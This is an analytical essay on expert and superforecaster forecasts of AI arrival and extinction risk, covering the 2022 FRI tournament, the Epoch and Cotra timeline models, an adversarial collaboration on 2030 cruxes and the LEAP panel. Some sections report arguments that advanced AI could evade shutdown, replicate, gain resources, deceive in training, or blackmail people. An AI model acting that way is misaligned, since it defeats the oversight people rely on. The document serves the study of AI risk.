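In the TAI split, the arrival share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, depending on which forecasts of explosive growth are used. The AI experts' forecasts are inconsistent, since they gave such growth a 15% chance by 2070 but only 5% by 2100. Substituting the survey's 2100 forecasts, 5% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters, lowers the arrival ratio to 1.7 and the arrival share to 32%. Substituting the tournament's forecasts, 25% and 2.75%, raises the ratio to 9.1 and the share to 67%, though only five AI experts gave those forecasts.

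The ratio between the two groups' AGI forecasts seems steadier. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts answered questions about AGI inconsistently in the same way. About 26% of superforecasters rated AGI by 2070 at least 50% likely, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. The experts' figures, 36% and 61%, are 1.4 and 1.6 times as high, both close to the 1.5 in the table.

### Extinction risk without AGI by 2070

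The two-factor calculation leaves out worlds in which AGI does not arrive by 2070. AI could still cause extinction there, because AGI might arrive in 2080 or because less capable systems might be dangerous enough. The full formula has two branches:

P(AI extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if so) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if not)

The survey and tournament forecasts together imply each group's estimate of extinction risk without AGI, *x*. For the superforecasters, 0.225% = 13% × 1% + 87% × *x*, so *x* is about 0.11%. For the AI experts, 2% = 20% × 6% + 80% × *x*, so *x* is 1%, about nine times the superforecasters' figure. Scenarios with AGI account for about 60% of each group's total.

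If either group adopted the other's forecast for the arrival of advanced AI, the gap between their extinction estimates would shrink by only about a tenth on a log scale. With the experts' 20% arrival forecast, the superforecasters' extinction estimate would rise from 0.225% to 0.29%, and the ratio of the experts' 2% to that estimate would fall from 8.9 to 7.0. With the superforecasters' 13% arrival forecast, the experts' extinction estimate would fall to 1.65%, or 7.3 times the superforecasters'.

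With TAI in place of AGI, the same exercise closes between 3% and 16% of the gap, far less than the 56% from the simple calculation. This is because worlds with TAI by 2070 account for only about a fifth of either group's extinction estimate. The AI experts' numbers imply a 1.8% chance of extinction without TAI by 2070, not far below the 3% with it, so raising or lowering the chance of TAI barely changes their total.

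These figures probably understate the role of arrival beliefs. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2075 counts as expecting no AGI by 2070, so disagreements about whether AGI will arrive in the last thirty years of the century are included in the missing term, the chance of extinction without AGI by 2070. The experts expected advanced AI earlier, and may have put that chance higher partly because they thought AGI was likely to arrive soon after 2070.

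### Other weaknesses in the calculation

Multiplying a group's median chance of AGI by its median chance of extinction if AGI arrives does not generally give its median overall risk. Suppose Ruth thinks AGI is 2% likely and extinction 20% likely if it arrives, Sam says 10% and 1%, and Yusuf says 50% and 2%. Their overall risks are 0.4%, 0.1% and 1%, with a median of 0.4%. The median chance of AGI is 10% and the median chance of extinction if it arrives is 2%, which multiply to 0.2%, half the actual median. An error of this size in only one group would change the ratio between the two groups' estimated risks by a factor of two.

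Geometric means would avoid this problem, because the geometric mean of a set of products equals the product of the geometric means. An analyst with the individual answers could calculate the split exactly. The method fails for anyone who answered zero, as at least one superforecaster did on extinction by 2030. The analyst would have to replace each zero with a small number, and the result could depend on the number chosen.

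The tournament and survey questions also differed. In the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI. In the survey, FRI asked them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction, without specifying a cause. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* gives the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100 from any cause as 1% and 6%, the same as the survey medians for extinction given AGI.

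If participants took the survey question literally, they thought AGI would add nothing to the total risk of extinction. The AI experts' 3% for extinction after TAI would be stranger still, because it is half of the 6% for extinction from any cause. Some of them may have thought rapid growth would make the world safer, but many participants were probably thinking only of extinction caused by AI. The comparison is also imperfect, because Karger's 6% covers all the experts, while the 3% comes from AI specialists only.

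The literal reading would make little difference to the AGI split. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction by any cause minus the median for extinction by AI leaves about 0.6% of other risk for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. Subtracting that other risk from the survey answers leaves AI risks of about 0.4% and 3% given AGI, a ratio close to eight, and would lower the arrival share from 19% to about 17%.

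Earlier arrival also leaves more years before 2100 in which AI could cause extinction. The AI experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, leaving 54 and 40 years. If the danger were the same every year, the extra years alone would make the experts' risk of extinction after arrival 1.35 times the superforecasters'. Including this effect would raise the share of the gap explained by arrival beliefs for AGI from 19% to about a third. That is an upper estimate because the survey question assumed arrival by 2070, which rules out the latest dates and brings the two groups' expected dates closer together.

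The forecasts for 2200 suggest the experts thought that if AGI causes extinction, it will probably do so within a few decades. If the yearly risk were constant from 2046, their 6% estimate for 2100 would rise to about 16% by 2200, but they forecast 7%. The superforecasters spread the risk more evenly over time. Their estimate tripled from 1% to 3%, roughly what a constant yearly risk from 2060 would produce, since the exposure would lengthen from 40 years to 140. Part of the gap at 2100 therefore comes from different views about how soon after AGI a disaster would happen, and the ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from 6 in 2100 to 2.3 in 2200.

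The timing of the unpaid survey is another reason for caution. It was open both before and after the release of ChatGPT, so only some participants may have answered with ChatGPT in mind. If AI experts were more likely to answer after the release, it could have widened the gap in the arrival forecasts. It should have had less effect on forecasts of extinction after AGI, since participants were told to assume AGI had been achieved when answering that question.

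None of these problems reverses the result for AGI. Beliefs about when AGI arrives account for 18% or 19% of the extinction gap in the simple calculations, about 10% when the calculation includes the risk without AGI, and at most a third when it counts years of exposure. The TAI result is much less secure.

### What forecasts of spending and efficiency imply about arrival

Hadshar's exercise with two published timeline models gives another measure of when the groups expect advanced AI to arrive. Epoch's Direct Approach and Cotra's model, often called biological anchors, both forecast how much computation developers will be able to afford, based on trends in spending on the largest training run, the price of computing hardware, and the efficiency of training methods.

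The models differ mainly in how they estimate how much computation a transformative system would need. Cotra uses biological comparisons, while Epoch extrapolates scaling laws, which describe how language models' predictions improve as developers train them with more computation. The tournament had no question about this requirement, so Hadshar kept each model's estimate and replaced only the trends.

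The table shows the inputs and results for Epoch's model. The ten-year figures compound the yearly rates.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Epoch's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on the largest run | $35m | $60m | $60m |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Growth in spending over ten years | 1.9–2.8 times | 1.7–5.9 times | 19–660 times |
| Yearly efficiency gain, in orders of magnitude | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |
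| Efficiency gain over ten years | 8–100 times | 32–200 times | 130–3 million times |
| Median arrival of TAI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 66% | 74% | 80% |

Over ten years, the forecasts lead to very different spending levels than Epoch's defaults. At 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, a $35 million training run grows to about $100 million. At 34%, the bottom of Epoch's range, a $60 million run grows to more than $1.1 billion. The forecasters' ranges are also much narrower than Epoch's, which is surprising because they run between the median 5th and 95th percentiles, while Epoch's are meant to cover only 80% of the possibilities.

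Epoch's defaults are not necessarily better. They extrapolate past trends, and Hadshar notes that they don't represent the considered views of Epoch's staff. Growth of 91% a year could not continue for long, because one training run would eventually cost more than the budget of any company or government. But Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 puts actual spending above the superforecasters' 2024 figure by the time the tournament closed, so the low end is hard to defend.

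The model gives slightly different answers each time it runs, so Hadshar averaged five runs. She excluded three of about fifty results, which put the arrival of TAI after 2100, because they were decades away from the others and Epoch's team thought a glitch was likely. In one place, her write-up gives the chances by 2070 as 35% and 46%, rather than the 53% and 65% in the table. The table's figures are probably right, because a separate calculation for the survey respondents alone gave 54% and 64%. The 35% matches her result for Cotra's model and may have been copied from there.

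Cotra's model is less favourable to early arrival. The table compares the superforecasters' inputs with Cotra's own.

| | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Hardware price halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 1.6 years | 2–3.5 years |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2030 | 3% | 8% |
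| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 20% | 46% |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2100 | 60% | 78% |

Spending makes the most difference. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, then estimated how much companies would pay for a whole AI project and what fraction would go on the final training run. From this she calculated that spending would double every two years until 2040. She expected growth to slow after that, until spending reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy and grew only as fast as that economy. Over 25 years, spending grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but only about eightfold if it doubles every 8.4 years.

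The forecasts of hardware prices differ less, but still by a lot. Over the same 25 years, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper at Cotra's rate and about 70 times cheaper at the superforecasters' rate. Hadshar attributes the long-run difference mostly to Cotra's view that new technologies such as optical computing were more likely to cut prices than the superforecasters thought. Cotra also counted improvements specific to machine learning chips, which the tournament question did not cover. She called her hardware price forecast the least robust in her report.

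With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a median TAI arrival date of about 2090 (another of Hadshar's posts gives about 2080), compared with Cotra's own 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. The superforecasters' most optimistic inputs give a 32% chance that TAI will be affordable by 2050, and their most pessimistic give 7%, both below Cotra's 46%. The experts' most optimistic inputs give 51%.

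All of these dates depend on how much computation TAI requires. One reader of the comparison thought Cotra's estimate was far too high and said that using his own with her other inputs would give a median of about 2030. The difference between the superforecasters' trends and Cotra's moves the date by about forty years for someone who accepts her estimate, but matters much less for someone who accepts his.

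In Epoch's model, the two groups' forecasts of inputs such as spending, prices and efficiency give results for 2070 that differ by a factor of 1.2. If that difference replaces the one in the survey's arrival forecasts, beliefs about arrival account for 10% of the extinction gap using the 6-fold difference in extinction risk after AGI, or 16% using the 3-fold difference after TAI. In Cotra's model, the groups' median inputs give nearly the same result, so the share is close to zero. These figures are only a rough guide, because they combine forecasts from all the experts with extinction estimates from the AI specialists. They do show that the groups' forecasts of these inputs don't justify much disagreement about when AI will arrive.

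### Why the forecasters' stated chances were so much lower

The superforecasters put the chance of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, far below the 53% that Epoch's model gave from their inputs and the 35% that Cotra's gave. Much of this difference comes from the definitions, because the superforecasters' estimate requires output to grow by 15% in a single year and the two models' estimates do not. Cotra defines TAI as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and Epoch's date is when AI reaches human-level performance on a transformative task.

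The survey's AGI question is a useful halfway point between the model and the explosive-growth question, because it is about what AI can do and its economic test is less precise. The superforecasters' probability falls from 53% in the model to 13% for AGI and 3.75% for explosive growth, by factors of 4.1 and 3.5. The probability for all experts falls from 65% to 25% to 16%, by factors of 2.6 and 1.6.

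The groups' forecasts of TAI differ by a factor of 4.3. The model inputs contribute a factor of 1.2, the step from affordable computation to AGI contributes 1.6, and the step from AGI to explosive growth contributes 2.2. On a log scale, more than half of the disagreement is about the economic effects of AGI, and only about a seventh is about the trends that the forecasters were asked to predict.

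The participants and the models disagree in principle about whether affordable computation would lead to AGI. Both models assume that enough computation will produce a transformative system, while several teams argued that scaling laws might not hold and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. A superforecaster who accepts the 53% but sees only a one in four chance that computation will be enough would arrive at about 13%, the survey median. This view is coherent but strong, since it implies that developers would probably have enough computing power and still fail for decades.

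Cotra anticipated part of this objection. She expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI in the very near term, because data, testing and regulation would take time even if developers could afford the computation. She expected it to understate the chance around 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then. She was unsure which effect would be stronger for dates 10 to 50 years away. By her reasoning, the model's estimate for 2070 is roughly right or a little too low, and the bottlenecks that worried the superforecasters would have had half a century to be resolved.

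How the question was asked also seems to matter. Hadshar found that participants' direct forecasts for AGI or TAI were later than the dates she inferred from their other answers. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2050. Bostrom might accept a weaker standard, but he would have to affirm AGI twenty years earlier. People may find it easier to imagine a series of ordinary developments, such as cheaper chips and a philosopher changing his mind, than to assign a high probability to machines replacing all human labour. In that case the direct answers are too low, though the indirect ones could also be too high if participants never considered what they implied.

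The participants would probably have rejected the models' assumptions, so the results are better evidence about which beliefs are consistent with each other than about what the participants believed. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' trends and Epoch's estimate of the computation required can't consistently think that human-level AI by 2070 is very unlikely.

Using the models' figures instead of the survey answers would raise both groups' extinction estimates without bringing them much closer. With a 53% chance that advanced AI arrives and a 1% chance of extinction if it does, the superforecasters' risk would be 0.53%, about four times the 0.13% implied by their survey answers. With 65% and 6%, the experts' risk would be 3.9%, about three times their 1.2%. The experts' estimate would then be 7.4 times the superforecasters', down from 9.2 times. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters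 and experts think about existential risks* describes a later FRI project in which AI sceptics and worried forecasters nearly agreed about arrival. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group gave it 88%.

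## What happened when the two camps looked for decisive near-term questions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the later project that Karger described. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Psychologists call this format an adversarial collaboration. Opponents first show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree on what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the journal version.

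### Who took part and what they did

Eleven participants were sceptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. Each had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%, and the organisers or other participants had found them to be clear reasoners and good collaborators. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates.

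The groups forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI. This is broader than the tournament's extinction question because it also includes "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour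 each.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4 rather than anything a sceptic had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, because in a closing survey each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side's own members did.

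### How to measure what a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their scoring method with an invented forecaster, Alice, who gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her average future estimate is the same as her present one:

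0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

This holds for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected to be more worried later should already be more worried now. A useful score therefore has to count the size of the possible changes and ignore their direction. The researchers call their score the value of information. Their published figures match this formula for the size of a change from an old estimate *p* to a new estimate *q*, with logarithms to base ten:

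D = *q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

For Alice, D is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00266 if it is no. Weighting these by her own probabilities gives the value of the question:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

A question whose answer made Alice certain whether the catastrophe will happen would get the maximum score, 0.217. Her question scores 2.1% of that, similar to the best questions for the real concerned group.

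Scoring a change in forecast as a percentage of the most each forecaster could learn is fairer to sceptics. In raw terms, a move from 15% to 18% scores nearly nine times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the second forecaster has doubled their estimate. As a percentage, the move from 0.1% to 0.2% scores about six times as much as the move from 15% to 18%.

Many questions scored zero. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data include Eve, a sceptic who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 3%. She saw a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people by 2030, but her estimate of existential risk would be 3% whether or not one happened.

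### The best cruxes for each group

The table ranks each group's five highest-scoring 2030 questions by raw score. Participants gave the "if yes" estimates, and the researchers calculated the "if no" estimates. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and may not be consistent with each other.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Share of maximum value |
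|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | | | | |
| Median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
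| The US and China join a body for AI safety standards | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| **Concerned** | | | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
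| Same question, ten-minute version | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.74% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |

(Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend.)

The best question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, not as a reason to follow the crowd. Trust between the groups was limited. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. One sceptic said that if those researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them when they revised it.

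Questions about ordinary progress were mostly uninformative. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from finding out whether American economic growth averages 4% a year to 2030, or whether AI writes successful apps and publishable review articles. Milestones in coding and original mathematics had no informational value for the median sceptic and less than half a percent of the maximum for the median concerned participant. These participants evidently did not base their risk estimates on the kind of progress that benchmarks measure.

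The group medians understate what individuals could learn, because the best question differed from person to person. The median concerned participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%. For a sceptic whose estimate is 1%, a question worth 9.5% has roughly a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and an 80% chance of a no, which would lower it to 0.4%.

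### How much of the gap the strongest crux would close

A question can be valuable to two people without bringing them closer to agreement, so the researchers also calculated how much each question would be expected to reduce disagreement. They did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question had the largest expected effect on their disagreement.

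The pair with the median result were Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. They report 21.5 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they measured the disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converted the result back into points.

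Based on their own probabilities, neither Blake nor Yael expects their forecast to change on average. The expected narrowing comes from weighting Yael's possible updates by a lower probability of a yes than her own. If the answer is no, her forecast drops to 19.4%, which closes 15% of the gap. If the answer is yes, the gap widens in percentage points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's forecast hardly changes.

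The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The ratio between them would fall from 250 to 25, closing 42% of the gap in orders of magnitude. But the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Combining the two medians' odds as before gives a 5.5% chance of a yes and an expected closure of about 4%. The crux is expected to close little of the gap on either scale, though a yes could matter a great deal.

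The expected effects are small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The researchers also tested one question at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either camp.

Some questions would drive the groups further apart. The question that would do this most was whether the alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not move in either case. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so the gap would probably widen.

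### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

The two groups gave nearly the same high chance that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The two groups differed much more in their other capability forecasts.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
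|---|---|---|
| Milestone in AI coding by 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| AI assembles a complex model car from instructions by 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software, unasked, by 2030 | 2% | 10% |
| Computation needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month by 2030 | 2% | 15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
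| World output grows over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics expected as much progress as the concerned group in coding, and more in mathematics. The groups disagreed about AI that acts independently, improves itself or transforms the economy. On explosive growth, the highest sceptic forecast (11.2%) was below the lowest forecast from the concerned group (15%).

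Whether beliefs about capabilities explain the gap in risk therefore depends on the milestone, as it did in the tournament's postmortem survey. If the milestone is powerful AI, the implied risk once it arrives is 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13% for the sceptics and 20% / 0.88 = 23% for the concerned group, and differences over whether it arrives explain none of the gap. If the milestone is explosive growth by 2070, the sceptics' probability that it happens is lower by a factor of 21.5, and their estimate of the risk if it does (0.5% against 26%) is lower by a factor of 52. The difference over whether it happens then accounts for about 44% of the gap on a log scale.

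Ten participants thought explosive growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would be a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was close.

The camps also moved closer over longer periods. A participant suggested a survey on a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

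| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. Over the thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of this agreement comes from the breadth of the list of outcomes. On deliberate extinction by an AI before 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%, a 600-fold difference. Forecasts for the year 3023 also have no track record behind them and are closer to statements of general outlook.

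### Why the same AI looked dangerous to one camp and manageable to the other

The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that could overpower humanity. Self-driving cars had shown how hard the last few percent of a job can be to automate, and the sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people. Physical skills also tend to be harder for machines than abstract reasoning. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that society would hold powerful AI back because of its cost or by agreement, and the concerned group gave 4%.

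The concerned group expected a short delay. Some thought that combining existing methods with more computing power would be enough. Human-level AI would then speed up AI research, because it would work faster and more cheaply than people. It wouldn't need robots either, since it could act through computer systems or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

The camps also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same useful things, such as resources and freedom from interference. The group argued that humans could be a threat or an obstacle to almost any goal, and that an AI could behave well in training but pursue something else in unfamiliar conditions. It also expected that someone would eventually give a very capable system an open-ended goal, and that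 safer systems with built-in limits might be unable to stop it.

The sceptics agreed that AI could have dangerous goals but saw no reason to think this likely, since few of the enormous range of possible goals require getting rid of humanity. One sceptic noted that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody tries to exterminate every cockroach. Deception and violence also use up resources and put whoever uses them at risk. Others thought that AI trained on human writing, and descended from earlier systems with human restrictions, would probably absorb human values.

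The two groups also disagreed about whether an AI could kill everyone. The sceptics stressed how hard this would be, and expected early accidents to provoke regulation and better safeguards. They added that other AI systems might have an incentive to keep order. The concerned group replied that an AI able to kill most people would have reasons to kill the rest, such as removing a threat and taking their resources. They expected commercial and political competition to discourage caution, and pointed out that years of work on alignment by capable people had produced little progress.

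The two camps argued from different defaults. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while her side lists the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items and each thing that must go wrong has a 25% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. If each thing that must go right has a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians, and no individual step looks extreme.

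The choice of list depends on what each camp treats as normal. Sceptics started from the premise that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and recalled failed predictions of disaster, such as those about the millennium bug. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought past rates were a poor guide to something unprecedented, so they relied more on theory. A benchmark result would not refute either starting point, because neither is a forecast of AI capability.

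### What a small and polarised sample can support

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups does not show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. The concerned group's final estimate was 167 times the sceptics', whereas the AI experts' estimate in the tournament was eight times the superforecasters'. The sceptics' 0.12% was less than a third of the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, even though it covered a wider outcome. The concerned group's 20% was nearly seven times the AI experts' 3%, and the wider outcome probably explains little of that difference. The reasons these 22 people gave may not be the ones that separate a typical AI expert from a typical superforecaster.

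Another limitation is that the funder, Open Philanthropy, helped select the concerned group. Its staff knew people who could argue the case for concern well, and those people may have shared a particular version of that case.

The definition of catastrophe seems to have mattered more to some readers than to the participants. One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that he thought extinction was much less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI, and he objected to the focus on it. The researchers replied that they had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The camps remained far apart on that question, with a median of 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned group. The reader answered that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI taking control, though he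 acknowledged that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him. He thought the AI would probably keep some humans alive and the economy would grow enormously, so neither extinction nor collapse would occur.

The conditional forecasts are fragile. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes, the concerned group put the chance of this at 9%, and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened at 37%. After an hour, the figures fell to 5% and 17%. Most of the cruxes got only ten minutes. The researchers also discarded 13 logically inconsistent answers, about 2% of the total, and only a few questions kept their rank once the analysis allowed for chance.

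None of the 2030 cruxes could have resolved as a no by late 2026, because none had reached its deadline. A yes can come at any time, but the conditions are strict. For the METR question, an evaluator has to conclude that leading models can do all three things it lists, so evidence that a model can do one is not enough. One reader also asked whether evading deactivation meant keeping spare copies running or breaking into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder. The concerned group would lower its estimates only after a no, so the narrowing expected from the strongest crux can't happen before the end of 2030.

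## What later panels forecast after AI progress beat expectations

Superforecasters now expect advanced AI about as soon as experts do, and on some questions sooner. It is less clear whether their estimates of the danger have also risen, because nobody appears to have asked both groups the tournament's AI extinction question again. The best evidence comes from a panel that FRI has surveyed regularly since 2025 and a small pilot study it ran with METR.

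### A panel that answers every month

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each monthly survey, or wave, has a theme, such as scientific discovery or security. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves.

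For LEAP, FRI sought out the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so LEAP's experts should be less self-selected than the tournament's. The panel also repeats some questions, so an analyst can compare a person's answers at two dates.

In the first three waves, the experts and superforecasters largely agreed, and where they differed the experts usually expected a little more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Individuals disagreed much more than the groups did. On the Millennium Prize forecast, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter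 gave one below 30%.

The first wave asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario, the one closest to what leaders of AI companies were predicting, as the best match for the world in 2030. The average expert answered 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally described this widely discussed result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is a different quantity. Suppose Nadia sees a 30% chance of a future in which 70% of the panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects 3% to choose it. Her answer is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3% = 23%, although she thinks a rapid world is 30% likely. Hugo is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will wrongly choose "rapid", so he also answers 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after a reader pointed out the mistake.

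### When each group now expects AGI

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead describes the standard as beating the best human performance, so panellists may have had different standards in mind.

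Panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both groups. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened. The median was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was 2046 among the AI experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. These medians include dates after 2100, and excluding those dates would make them earlier. The superforecasters' 90% range was 2035 to 2120, so linear interpolation between their percentiles gives an estimated chance of about 80% that advanced AI arrives by 2100. The median of their forecasts for dates before 2100 is then their 40th percentile, which is about 2054. The same method makes the experts' median only a year earlier.

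| Group | Advanced AI, 2022 | Advanced AI, 2022, if before 2100 | AGI, 2026, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2054 | 2047 |
| Experts | 2046 | 2045 | 2050 |

The groups' forecast dates were 14 years apart in 2022, or about nine after the correction. They are now three years apart, and the superforecasters' date is earlier.

The 2022 figure came from nine AI specialists in a self-selected group, while the 2026 figure comes from a much broader panel. The 2026 standard is also probably harder to meet, because a system could pass the tournament's four tests and still be worse than a good accountant or lawyer at most of their work. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical.

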